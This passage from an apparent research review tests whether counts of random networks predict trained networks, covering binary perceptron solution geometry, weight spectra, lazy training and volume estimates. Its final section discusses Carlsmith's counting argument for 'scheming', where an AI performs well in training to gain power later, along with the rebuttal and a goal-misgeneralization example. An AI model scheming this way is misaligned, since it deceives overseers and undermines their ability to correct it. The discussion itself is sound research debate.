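Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, propose that the results conflict because the experiments used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images, and Pakman and colleagues say Yang and colleagues used many more. Pakman and colleagues therefore measured typical networks using 30, 300 and 600 training images.

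They used networks of about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. They wanted to count the networks with each combination of training and test accuracy. Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, is similar to the sampler that Kaneko and Kikuchi used for gene networks. It moves through the possible networks by flipping a few weights at a time, typically three to nine, and keeps a running estimate, g, of how many networks there are at each combination. A move from an old combination to a new one goes ahead with probability

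min(1, g(old) / g(new))

As in that sampler, the rule favours rarer combinations. After every step, the program multiplies the estimate for the current combination by a factor greater than 1, which makes the walk less likely to return to it. Once the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, the program reduces the factor and repeats the process. The estimates settle as the factor approaches 1.

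To save time, Pakman and colleagues included only networks with at most five training errors, divided the range of test accuracies among several walks, and let neighbouring walks exchange networks. They then found the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors. Test accuracies were so concentrated around this value that random sampling would almost always give a network near it. The table shows the results for their basic design on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Each task has ten classes, so guessing would be 10 percent accurate. Gradient descent here uses all the training images at every step, while SGD uses small batches.

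| Images | Number for training | Typical random network that fits | Gradient descent | SGD | Error rate of typical network divided by that of gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% | 1.6 |
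| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% | 1.4 |

The typical network improves greatly with more data, as the theory predicts. On MNIST, it goes from 30.2 percentage points behind gradient descent to 13.5. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the search matters most when data are scarce, and that the volume of good solutions matters more as data accumulate. However, they do not regard volume as a basic explanation, because generalization depends on the function being learned. In their view, good solutions occupy a large volume when that function is simple, because random networks tend to compute simple functions.

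The gap did not close in any of their experiments. With 600 images, trained networks were still ahead by 5.4 to 13.5 points, depending on the design, the images and the training method. In a few cases the gap grew between 300 and 600 images.

A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink as both methods approach 100 percent, even if one remains much better. The last column of the table avoids this problem by comparing error rates. With more data, the typical network's error rate gets closer to that of gradient descent on Fashion-MNIST but moves further away on MNIST, as it does for the deeper and wider designs. Whether gradient descent loses its advantage therefore depends on the task and on how we measure the advantage.

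The amount of data also doesn't explain the results of Yang and colleagues. Their MNIST experiment used only 250 training images, and their spiral task used 40 data points. With 300 MNIST images, Pakman and colleagues still found trained networks ahead by 6.5 to 16.6 points.

Differences in width may also explain some of the conflict. The MNIST network of Yang and colleagues had only 362 weights, and about 175 times as many training images per weight as the smallest network of Pakman and colleagues had with 300 images. Peleg and Hein found that SGD improves with width while Guess and Check does not, so typical networks should compare best with SGD when networks are narrow. The results of Pakman and colleagues only partly fit this explanation. With 600 images, SGD's lead was largest in the wider design on both datasets, but gradient descent's was largest there only on Fashion-MNIST. The wider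 random networks also did slightly better than the basic ones in five of the six comparisons.

Mingard and colleagues found that trained and random networks agreed closely at a width of 1,024 units, and agreed more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. This supports the idea that data matter, so width cannot be the whole explanation.

The studies also used different criteria for whether a network fits the data. Peleg and Hein accepted any network with no training errors, as did Pakman and colleagues, and in both studies trained networks did better than random ones. Chiang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues compared networks at equal loss, and Mingard and colleagues required outputs close to fixed values in their main experiment. In these three studies, random networks did about as well as trained ones or better. A stricter criterion removes networks that fit the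 data with little margin, so some of the apparent effect of the search depends on the criterion. The criterion cannot account for the whole difference, because Peleg and Hein found that SGD did better even at equal loss.

Varying the amount of data, the width and the criterion separately in one type of network could show how much each contributes, but it would take a lot of computation. The longest run by Pakman and colleagues took 27 days, for a network with about 152,000 two-valued weights and 600 training images. The two-valued weights also leave some doubt about the size of the gaps, because gradient methods cannot train such weights directly. Pakman and colleagues had to adjust ordinary weights and use only their signs, and the accuracy of the trained networks often varied by several points between runs.

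## How can learning algorithms find solutions that are rare among all solutions?

The experiments on image recognition are hard to reconcile partly because nobody can count the solutions of a realistic network exactly. Mathematicians and physicists can analyze a simpler network, the binary perceptron, much more fully. They have proved that almost all of its solutions have a property that the solutions found by a broad class of learning algorithms almost never have.

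A binary perceptron is a single artificial neuron with N weights, each either +1 or −1. Like the neuron at the start of the report, it outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs, which are also +1 or −1, but it has no constant term. The task is to classify αN patterns, each a random list of inputs with a randomly chosen correct output. A solution is a setting of the weights that classifies every pattern correctly. The number of patterns per weight, α, is called the density.

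A given setting classifies each pattern correctly with probability 1/2, so it classifies all αN patterns correctly with probability 2^(−αN). There are 2^N settings, so the average number of solutions is 2^N × 2^(−αN) = 2^(N(1−α)). This average exceeds 1 whenever the density α is below 1, but a few unusual sets of patterns with enormous numbers of solutions inflate it, so typical sets can run out of solutions at a lower density. In 1989, the physicists Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard predicted that this happens at a density of about 0.833. Jian Ding and Nike Sun proved one half of this prediction and Brice Huang proved the other. Both proofs relied on numerical conditions that Shmalo (2026) verified by computer in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*.

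### Why almost every solution is isolated

Suppose a perceptron has 10,001 weights and classifies 4,000 patterns correctly, a density of about 0.4. The sums are typically around 100 in size, and changing one weight moves each of them by 2, so only patterns with a sum of 1 on the correct side of zero can become misclassified. If we treat the patterns as random apart from being classified correctly, there are about 64 of these. Changing any one weight misclassifies about half of them, and the chance that it misclassifies none is about one in 2^64, or one in 18 billion billion. With only 10,001 weights to try, there is almost certainly no single change that leads to another solution.

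Changing more weights at once puts more patterns at risk, but there are also more ways to do it. Gong and Li (2026) bound both effects in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*. Each way of changing k weights contributes at most e^(−c√(Nk)), where c is a positive constant that depends on the density, and there are at most (eN/k)^k ways. The product is tiny when k is a small enough fraction of N. They conclude that at every density, almost every solution differs from all others in at least a fixed fraction of its weights. The share of exceptions shrinks at least as fast as e^(−c′√N), for another positive constant c′.

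Physicists had predicted this isolation long before, and some took it to mean that learning would be hard. In the example, changing one weight of a typical solution causes about 32 errors, changing 10 causes about 80, and changing 100 about 250. A search only 10 weights away from such a solution still makes about 80 errors, so the error count gives little indication of how close it is. In some other problems with isolated solutions, the best known algorithms fail. Haiping Huang and Yoshiyuki Kabashima therefore argued in 2014 that isolation explains why binary perceptrons are hard to train.

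### The solutions that algorithms find

Nevertheless, four simple algorithms described in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) solve large problems up to densities between 0.69 and 0.75, in time roughly proportional to problem size.

To test whether these solutions were isolated, Baldassi and colleagues started from one and changed weights at random, accepting only changes that led to another solution. The walk reached distances proportional to N, which would be impossible from an isolated solution. They also estimated that the number of solutions at such distances grows exponentially with N.

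Solutions like these can exist because some weight settings classify every pattern correctly by a margin. In the example with 10,001 weights, suppose that every sum is on the correct side by at least 11. Changing five weights moves a sum by at most 10, so it cannot cause an error. Each of the about 8 × 10^17 ways to change exactly five weights therefore gives another solution.

In a typical solution, about 8 percent of the 4,000 sums are below 11. On average over possible sets of patterns, only about one solution in 10^144 has no sums that small. But the average number of solutions is about 10^1,806, so there are still a huge number of these rare solutions.

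Baldassi and colleagues measured crowding with a quantity they called local entropy. If n(W, d) is the number of solutions that differ from a solution W in a fraction d of the weights, the local entropy is

S(W, d) = ln n(W, d) / N

A typical solution has no others within a small distance. To study solutions that have many others nearby, Baldassi and colleagues weighted each solution by n(W, d)^y, which equals exp(yN × S(W, d)). At y = 0 all solutions count equally, and as y increases, those with more solutions nearby dominate. This weighting has the same exponential form as the formula for selection, with local entropy in place of log fitness.

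They then used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is usually reliable but not rigorous, which indicated that dense clusters of solutions exist at every density below 0.833. Very close to the centre of a cluster, solutions are almost as plentiful as they would be with no patterns to classify, although the dense region shrinks as the density increases.

A step-by-step search may well end up in a dense cluster of solutions, even though it does not count the solutions nearby. A dense cluster is a large target, because reaching any of its solutions is enough. Errors also increase more gradually with distance from a dense cluster than from an isolated solution, so a search can approach the cluster without getting every weight exactly right.

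Baldassi and colleagues tested the value of crowding by building a search that scored each setting by the estimated number of solutions near it instead of by its errors. It solved problems up to a density of at least 0.65 in nearly linear time. Simulated annealing, a standard random search that tries to reduce errors, takes time that grows exponentially with N.

### Learning from a teacher

Random labels leave nothing to generalize, so Baldassi and colleagues also studied the case where a second binary perceptron, the teacher, determines the correct outputs. A solution that shares a fraction a of its weights with the teacher has an error rate of arccos(2a − 1)/π on new patterns. For example, a solution that matches 90 percent of the teacher's weights misclassifies about 20 percent of new patterns.

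Many solutions exist in this version of the problem up to a density of about 1.245, above which only the teacher's own weights fit. Below that density, typical solutions are again isolated, and so is the teacher. One of the simple algorithms found solutions that made fewer errors on new patterns than typical solutions do, and their error rate closely matched the one calculated for the most crowded solutions. A prediction based on typical solutions would therefore overestimate the algorithm's error rate on new patterns.

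A solution surrounded by many others has a lower error rate than a typical solution, probably because it resembles their majority vote, in which individual mistakes tend to cancel. Averaging over all the solutions, including isolated ones, would lower the error rate further. The full set of solutions therefore contains more information about the teacher than a typical solution does.

### What mathematicians have proved

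Much of the early rigorous work used a symmetric variant that Aubin, Perkins and Zdeborová introduced in *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons* (2019) because it is easier to analyse. In this model, a pattern is satisfied if its sum is close enough to zero, whether positive or negative. Reversing every weight of a solution gives another solution, and the average number of solutions is close enough to the typical number for standard calculations to work. In *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron* (2021), Perkins and Xu established under a mathematical assumption that almost all solutions of this model are isolated. Emmanuel Abbe, Shuangping Li and Allan Sly proved it by a different method the same year.

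Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) then proved in *Binary perceptron* that the exceptions in both models include a very large cluster when the density is low enough. One can move through this cluster by changing one weight at a time without causing an error. In the symmetric model, the cluster contains two solutions that differ in every weight. In the original model, for any fraction below 1, it contains two solutions that differ in at least that fraction of the weights if the density is low enough.

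They also proved that an efficient algorithm, based on earlier work by Jeong Han Kim and James Roche, reaches this cluster. In the original model, the algorithm first sets most of the weights arbitrarily. It then finds the patterns that are furthest from being correct and sets each weight in the next block to the value that brings most of those patterns closer to being correct. It repeats this with fewer and fewer patterns until all the weights are set. The running time grows at most as the square of N.

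| Finding | Symmetric model | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all solutions are isolated | Proved in 2021 | Proved in 2026 |
| A very large connected cluster exists at low density | Proved | Proved |
| An efficient algorithm reaches that cluster | Proved | Proved |
| The cluster is a vanishing share of all solutions | Proved | Proved, through the 2026 result on isolation |
| Connected clusters that span a fixed fraction of the weights exist at every density below capacity | Proved | Proved if the capacity varies continuously with the required margin |
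| Dense clusters break up near a density of 0.77 | Does not apply | Physics calculation |
| Solutions from algorithms generalize better than typical ones | Not studied in this work | Physics calculation and simulation |

These theorems leave open whether some other algorithm might find isolated solutions. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rules this out for stable algorithms. An algorithm is stable if a slight random change to all the patterns usually changes only a vanishing fraction of the weights it outputs. The method of Kim and Roche is stable, and Gong and colleagues expect that several other algorithms are too.

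The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a stable algorithm almost always finds an isolated solution. If we change the patterns slightly, its new solution must be close to the old one, with no other solution nearby. But any one setting near the old solution has at most about an even chance of solving the changed problem, so we can divide the nearby settings into two groups, each with a reasonable chance of containing a solution. Settings that are close together give similar sums, so a solution in one group makes a solution in the other more likely. Sometimes, then, there will be two solutions near the old one, which contradicts the assumption.

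The argument shows that a stable algorithm can find an isolated solution at most about 84 percent of the time. If the algorithm's probability of finding any solution approaches 1 as N grows, the probability that its solution is isolated approaches zero. Gong and Li combine this result with their own theorem to show that, at any density where such an algorithm works, it almost always outputs a non-isolated solution, even though these are a vanishing share of all solutions.

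### Where efficient algorithms stop

If efficient algorithms depend on dense clusters, they should fail when the clusters break up. In the 2015 calculation, at densities up to about 0.77, the highest local entropy at each distance rose steadily with distance. At higher densities the calculation became inconsistent, which Baldassi and colleagues took as a sign that the large connected structure was breaking into separate pieces.

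More recent estimates agree. In *Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons*, Stojnic (2025) used a different mathematical technique and found that local entropy breaks down between 0.77 and 0.78. In *Binary perceptron computational gap* (2025), Stojnic estimated the limit for efficient algorithms without calculating local entropy and obtained about 0.776. The best practical algorithms reach densities of 0.75 to 0.77. Efficient algorithms therefore seem unable to find the solutions that exist at densities between about 0.78 and 0.833.

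This agreement suggests that local entropy sets the limit, but nobody has proved it. *Parametric RDT approach to computational gap of symmetric binary perceptron* (2026) describes the connection as a mystery.

Proofs that an efficient algorithm works cover only much lower densities. Kim and Roche's proof covered densities below 0.005, and a 2025 proof by Li, Tselil Schramm and Kangjie Zhou reached 0.1. *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron* (Jo and Lee, 2026) raised this to about 0.327 with an algorithm that sets the weights one at a time and must fix each weight before receiving the inputs that later weights will multiply. Jo and Lee also proved that no algorithm with this restriction can work reliably above about 0.367. Practical algorithms reach much higher densities because they can revise their choices.

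In *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) found exact limits on how high a smooth score a broad class of gradient-based methods can reach over all the patterns. Their theorem does not directly give the density at which algorithms stop classifying every pattern correctly.

In the symmetric model, the answer is known fairly precisely when the density α is very low. The difficulty then depends on the tolerance, which is how far from zero each sum may be. Barbier, El Alaoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron*, calculated the tolerance at which the solutions around certain rare, high-quality ones break into separate groups. It is proportional to √(α/ln(1/α)), the same form as a known barrier for many efficient algorithms. Existing algorithms have been proven to work only when the tolerance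 is at least proportional to √α. Better algorithms might work in the narrow range between these two tolerances, or the barrier might have a different explanation.

### Predicting from the wrong count

In the binary perceptron, the conditioned ensemble and the selected population are almost completely different. A stable learning algorithm that works reliably almost never finds an isolated solution, although most solutions are isolated. A prediction that gives every solution equal weight is therefore almost always wrong, even if it includes all of them. The prediction gets worse as the network grows, because isolated solutions become a larger share of the total while the algorithm becomes even less likely to find one. Counting solutions more accurately would not help, because the error comes entirely from ignoring which solutions the search tends to find.

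In RNA, the most frequent shapes are also the easiest to find because many sequences share each of them. Isolated perceptron solutions are common as a group, but each is a single point with no other solution near it, so their large number does not make any one of them easy to reach. To predict the result of a search, we need to know how solutions are arranged as well as how many there are.

Counting chains of solutions, in which each solution differs only slightly from the next, can take this into account. Barbier (2026) does this in *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable*, giving a solution more weight the more chains lead away from it and giving isolated solutions none. In the symmetric model, this calculation gives a density above which connected solutions no longer exist, and Barbier uses it to identify where training is easy. Large evolving populations gather around robust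 gene networks in a similar way. This is still a frequency argument, but the measure of frequency now depends on how the search moves.

Real networks differ from the binary perceptron in ways that could weaken the effect. The theorems concern a single neuron, very large N and random patterns, whereas images and text have structure that a network can learn. The teacher is also simple, being another perceptron of the same kind. Baldassi and colleagues trained a multilayer network with about ten million two-valued weights on the MNIST digits, and it misclassified only 1.25 percent of new images. Its solution belonged to a large, dense cluster, and solutions reached by moving away from it generalized less well. This fits the accuracy gaps between trained and typical image classifiers, but it is one experiment on an easy dataset.

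The difficulty of finding solutions near capacity may come mainly from two-valued weights. A perceptron with continuous weights that must classify every pattern correctly has a single connected region of solutions, so none can be isolated. In *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks*, Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2023) studied a harder case with continuous weights, in which the solutions need not form such a simple region. Algorithms again tended to end in wide, flat regions where these existed, and the solutions there generalized much better. When those regions broke up with more patterns per weight, the algorithms still seemed to find solutions all the way to capacity, because every solution still had many others around it. The researchers expect the difference between discrete and continuous weights to be smaller in deep networks, but they have not calculated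 this.

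## How far do trained weights depart from their initial distribution?

Anyone with a neural network's weights can compare them with the random numbers that training started from. If training barely moves the weights, the statistics of random networks should largely determine what trained networks do, but a sample of random networks may be little use for predicting trained ones whose weights have moved far.

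### What random weights look like

The weights between two layers form a matrix, with a row for each unit in one layer and a column for each unit in the other. Multiplying by a matrix stretches some inputs more than others. The matrix's singular values are the stretch factors along a set of perpendicular directions, called singular vectors. For example, the matrix with rows 2, 1 and 1, 2 triples any input whose two entries are equal and leaves unchanged any input whose entries are negatives of each other, so its singular values are 3 and 1.

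If the entries of a large matrix are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ, its singular values follow a known curve, the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. For n rows and m columns, with m no larger than n, nearly all of them lie between

σ√n (1 − √(m/n)) and σ√n (1 + √(m/n))

With 4,000 rows, 1,000 columns and σ = 0.01, the singular values of the initial matrix range from 0.32 to 0.95. Suppose training adds 0.002 to every weight. That is a fifth of a standard deviation, so it would be hard to notice in any single weight, but it produces a singular value of about 4. Singular values can reveal a pattern that many weights share even when each weight still looks random.

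Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared trained image-recognition networks with this baseline. In small or old networks such as LeNet5, most singular values still fitted the random curve and a few stood above it. In larger ones, such as AlexNet and Inception, the singular values had a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values were much more common than the random curve allows and no clear edge separated them from the rest. They proposed that training moves a matrix through a series of stages, from random-like to heavy-tailed. They moved a small version of AlexNet through these stages by reducing the batch size from 500 images to 2, and its accuracy on new images rose along the way. Batch size is part of the search, so the search affects how far the weights end up from random ones.

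In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) emphasized how much of the weights' randomness remains after training. They trained networks with three hidden layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and also examined large published networks. After training, most singular values still followed a slightly adjusted Marchenko–Pastur curve. The gaps between neighbouring singular values and the entries of most singular vectors also matched predictions for random matrices. Only the vectors with the largest singular values clearly differed from random ones, which suggests that they carry what the network learned.

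Thamm and colleagues also questioned Martin and Mahoney's description of the heavy tails as a power law, in which the frequency of large values falls as a fixed power of their size. The tails were heavy, but statistical tests rejected a power law in six of the eight layers that Thamm and colleagues checked.

A random-looking matrix may still contain learned information. Thamm and colleagues point out that if a network learned to copy another network with random weights, its own weights would look random even if it copied perfectly. A layer can also matter without having learned anything. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one of them with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. The partly frozen network reached 46 percent accuracy and the other reached 53.5 percent. They then removed singular values that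 made up 80 percent of the total in those two layers. The fully trained network still reached 50 percent, but the partly frozen one did no better than guessing, because its later layers had learned to rely on details of the random signal.

### Language models

Staats and colleagues also compared three language models, BERT, Pythia 410M and Llama 3.1 8B, with the random baseline. These models use a mechanism called attention to calculate how relevant the other words in a text are to each word. The query matrices, which help calculate this relevance, had many singular values above the random range in all three models. The attention-output matrices, which process the result, stayed much closer to random.

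In language models, small singular values can also matter, as well as the largest ones. Staats and colleagues removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from Pythia's weight matrices. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage, but in some matrices removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle. In BERT, removing the small values before fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) hardly affected the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply.

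In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) tracked the spectra during training. They trained billion-weight models of the OLMo 2 design on 20 billion to 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and also examined published versions trained on trillions. The matrices started on the Marchenko–Pastur curve. By 20 billion tokens, a power-law tail had begun to form in the attention matrices. From 100 billion tokens on, these matrices developed isolated large values and several narrow peaks, which neither the random curve nor a power law describes well. In the other main part of the model, a power law still fit reasonably well, but the fit worsened as the model improved.

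Borodin and colleagues then trained the models further on specialized material such as mathematics. The models got much better at the new subject, but their singular values hardly changed. When they put the old singular values back into the specialized models, performance stayed the same. The models had learned the new material by changing their singular vectors, so comparing singular values alone would not have revealed what changed.

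Even so, the spectrum contains some information about model quality. In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) derived a score that can be computed from the last layer's singular values, without training or test data. With the best choice of scale, the score depends only on the ratio between the arithmetic and geometric means of the squared singular values. It predicted test accuracy among image networks and within the Pythia and Qwen3.5 language model families. In their theory, there is an optimal tail heaviness, so a heavier tail is not always better.

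### Lazy training and feature learning

A network can fit its training data while its weights hardly move. In this regime, called lazy training, the gradients of its outputs with respect to its weights stay almost constant, and the network behaves like a linear model built from its initial gradients. What it learns then depends on the data and on statistics that researchers can calculate before training. In feature learning, also called rich training, the gradients change substantially, so the initial statistics no longer determine the result.

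Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, give a condition that guarantees lazy training. Let f(w₀) be the network's starting outputs on the training data, y the correct outputs, Df the slopes, and D²f the rate at which the slopes change as the weights move. With squared error as the loss, training is lazy if

κ = ‖f(w₀) − y‖ × ‖D²f(w₀)‖ / ‖Df(w₀)‖²

is much smaller than 1. The bars measure the overall size of each quantity. A network that does not meet the condition may still turn out to be lazy.

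A large output scale makes training lazy because tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data. For example, let a model with one weight w have the output α(w² − 1), and let the correct output be 1. Training starts at w = 1, where the output is zero, and κ = 1/(2α). If α = 1, the weight has to grow to 1.41, which increases the slope by 41 percent. If α = 100, the weight only has to grow to 1.005, which increases the slope by 0.5 percent.

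Width can have the same effect. If we add up the outputs of m hidden units and divide by √m, κ shrinks roughly as 1/√m, so very wide networks become lazy. If we divide by m instead, κ need not shrink, and the units can keep changing however many there are. Results about very wide networks therefore depend on how the theorist scales the sum.

In a fully linear model, gradient descent can produce the same distribution of weights as keeping only the random draws that fit the training data. Suppose a model's output is w₁ + w₂, with both weights drawn independently from the same Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and its one training example requires an output of 2. Gradient descent changes both weights equally, so the sum moves to 2 while the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its random starting value. The difference has the same distribution among random draws whose sum happens to be 2, because the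 sum and difference of two such weights are independent, so the selected population is identical to the conditioned ensemble. A lazy neural network resembles this model, but the match is inexact because its starting output is not a fixed weighted sum of its starting weights.

Thamm and colleagues tested how lazy training affects their CIFAR-10 network by multiplying its outputs by a factor α and adjusting the loss to match.

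| Output scale α | Regime | Singular values of the second layer after training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rich | More large values than at α = 1 | 52.7% |
| 1 | Intermediate | Mostly random, with some large values | 55.2% |
| 5 | Lazy | Almost unchanged | 50.4% |

The lazy network does only a few points worse than the best one, although its weights look untrained. The small changes that training made to those weights still matter. When Thamm and colleagues put the starting weights back into the network's second layer, its accuracy fell from 50.4 to 42.3 percent. They could see what a layer had learned only by subtracting its starting weights from its final ones, which left a matrix with a few large singular values.

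Chizat and colleagues report that the convolutional networks commonly used for image recognition also perform worse under lazy training. They conclude that lazy training is unlikely to explain the main successes of neural networks.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* that language models also move far from their starting weights, so their training is not lazy. They trained GPT-style models of up to 4.5 billion weights with six optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. Different optimizers led to very different weights and internal signals.

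The optimizers nevertheless produced models with very similar patterns of error. If one model's error was lower than another's, it was lower by about the same amount on every token. After 2,000 steps, comparisons between Adam and each of the other five optimizers matched this pattern with a score above 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. Training on text from a different source could break the pattern. The result shows that a large difference in weights need not mean a large difference in behaviour. However, all six optimizers follow gradients, so it does not show that a random network with the same training loss would have the same strengths and weaknesses.

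### Priors that match trained weights

Bayesian researchers usually assume a prior in which every weight is an independent draw from the same Gaussian distribution. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2021) checked whether the weights of networks trained with SGD fit this assumption. In fully connected networks, where every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, the weights were heavy-tailed, with more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, neighbouring weights within a filter were strongly correlated.

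These statistics describe individual weights, so they are different evidence from a heavy-tailed spectrum. Wilson and colleagues note that a matrix can have a heavy-tailed spectrum without heavy-tailed entries.

Fortuin and colleagues then built these features into the prior, which improved accuracy on several image-classification tasks. They also studied the cold posterior effect, in which Bayesian neural networks often predict better when researchers artificially sharpen the posterior, giving even more probability to the weights that already had the most. Sharpening should not help if the prior and the model of the data are right, so the Gaussian prior is one possible cause. Heavy-tailed priors did reduce the effect in fully connected networks. But correlated priors slightly increased it in ResNets, a type of deep convolutional network, so an unrealistic prior cannot fully explain the effect.

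If a prior fitted to trained weights makes better predictions, this is weaker evidence that training was unimportant, because the prior already contains some of the effects of training. The same is true of Kauffman's refined ensembles.

### The volume around one trained network

Another way to measure this departure is to estimate the probability that randomly drawn weights land near a particular trained network. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) did this for Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They defined the network's neighbourhood as the weights reachable in a straight line from the trained ones without changing the model's predictions by more than a small amount (an average divergence of 0.01 nats, a unit of information).

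To measure the neighbourhood, they pick a random direction, move the weights along it, and find the distance r at which the predictions have changed too much. If the model has n weights, the volume is

volume = (volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions) × (average of rⁿ over all directions)

They then adapt the formula to weight each point by its probability under the Gaussian distribution from which the starting weights are drawn. This gives the chance that a randomly initialized network would fall in the neighbourhood.

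The power n makes the average very hard to estimate. With 31 million weights, increasing the radius by 1 percent multiplies rⁿ by about 10^134,000. Almost all the volume therefore lies in the few directions where the weights can move furthest, and a random sample of directions will probably miss them. Scherlis and Belrose use information that the Adam optimizer already stores to sample the flatter directions more often, then correct for the uneven sampling. This gives larger estimates, which are almost certainly more accurate because the method is extremely unlikely to overestimate by much. The chance of overestimating by a factor of 10^100, for instance, is at most one in 10^100, so the results are in practice lower bounds.

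For Pythia 31M, the estimate is one in 10^(360 million), an average factor of roughly 400 billion per weight. This factor reflects both how precisely the weights must be set and how far they have moved. At five standard deviations from zero, for example, the starting distribution is about 270,000 times less dense than at its centre.

The figure for Pythia is the probability of one network's neighbourhood, not of all networks that perform as well, so it does not refute the volume hypothesis, which concerns total volumes. If a layer has 1,000 hidden units, we can reorder them in about 10^2,567 ways without changing the function, and there may be far more good networks that are not reorderings of this one. Similarly, any one of Kaneko and Kikuchi's gene networks has a probability of about one in 10^145, although one in 10^16 is highly fit.

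Comparing neighbourhoods is more informative, though still indirect. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights in the normal way, and a second, "poisoned" one that was also trained to do badly on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training data, but the poisoned network generalized worse and ended with a smaller neighbourhood. We would expect this under the volume hypothesis if there are about as many neighbourhoods of each kind, which nobody has checked. Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest version of the hypothesis, that training samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior, is probably false for real networks.

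### How volume changes with more data

Networks trained on more data reach solutions surrounded by smaller regions of low training loss. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured these regions for networks trained on different amounts of data. A network trained on 60 MNIST digits classified 67.5 percent of new digits correctly, while the same design trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7 percent. Both kinds of solution fit the 60 digits, but when Fan and colleagues measured the loss on those 60 alone, the less accurate solutions had much larger regions.

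Solutions in larger regions therefore do not always generalize better, but the size of the regions may explain why training on 60 digits never finds the more accurate solutions. As the data increase, most of the solutions in large regions stop fitting, and the regions around the accurate solutions become large compared with those that remain. In the image tasks, the solution found with less data had a larger region than the solutions found with more data, when all were measured on the smaller dataset.

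In these tasks, the largest radius fell roughly as a power of the number of training examples, over a thousandfold range. For the basic MNIST network the exponent was −0.18, so ten times as much data reduced the radius by about a third. In a network with 100,000 weights, that would reduce the volume by a factor of about 10^18,000.

A small region is not a sign of good generalization either. When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled images to the training set, the resulting solutions generalized badly, and their regions were usually even smaller than those of solutions found by adding the same number of correctly labelled images.

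The pattern failed in two other tasks, wrap-around arithmetic and classifying points on a spiral. With enough data, training sometimes found solutions with smaller regions than other solutions that also fitted the data. Fan and colleagues suggest that these small regions may be so numerous that together they take up more space than the large ones. This is possible, but their method cannot test it because it measures one region at a time. The differences in these tasks were also no larger than the differences between repeated runs.

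Scherlis and Belrose propose a more direct test, measuring the volume of starting weights that lead to a given behaviour after training. Researchers could then compare this with the volume of all weights that already produce that behaviour. If the ratio of the two volumes were the same for every behaviour that fits the data equally well, training would be sampling fairly from the conditioned ensemble.

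## Can frequency arguments predict the goals of a trained AI system?

Some researchers use a frequency argument to predict what advanced AI systems will try to achieve. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines this argument in relation to scheming, which means performing well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. Training can reward only behaviour. If models with many different goals would all behave well in training, and developers intended only a few of those goals, then an unintended goal seems likely.

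In the strict version of the argument, a schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward, because behaving well now could help it pursue that goal later, while a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal. More kinds of schemer therefore earn high reward, so training should usually produce one, other things being equal. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight because there are many ways to end up with a schemer, unless something about training prevents it. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation and was trained by standard methods on varied long tasks.

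### Goals that look the same in training

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) disputes the argument and started a long debate among researchers. One commenter described a small-scale example of the problem, an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the program learned to go right instead of collecting the coin.

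Two goals that lead to the same behaviour on all the training data are like two equally fit genotypes, in that the criterion doesn't change the odds between them from those in the random ensemble. Only the search can change those odds, if it reaches one goal more easily than the other. A prediction about which goal the model ends up with therefore depends entirely on the measure and the search. The bound ε/p doesn't help, because nobody has shown that unintended goals are much rarer than good performance.

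More levels of the same kind would not have separated the two goals in the coin game. But when the researchers moved the coin to random places in a couple of percent of the training levels, the program learned to collect it. Out of 1,000 levels, about 20 would have a moved coin, and a program that only goes right would probably miss many of those coins.

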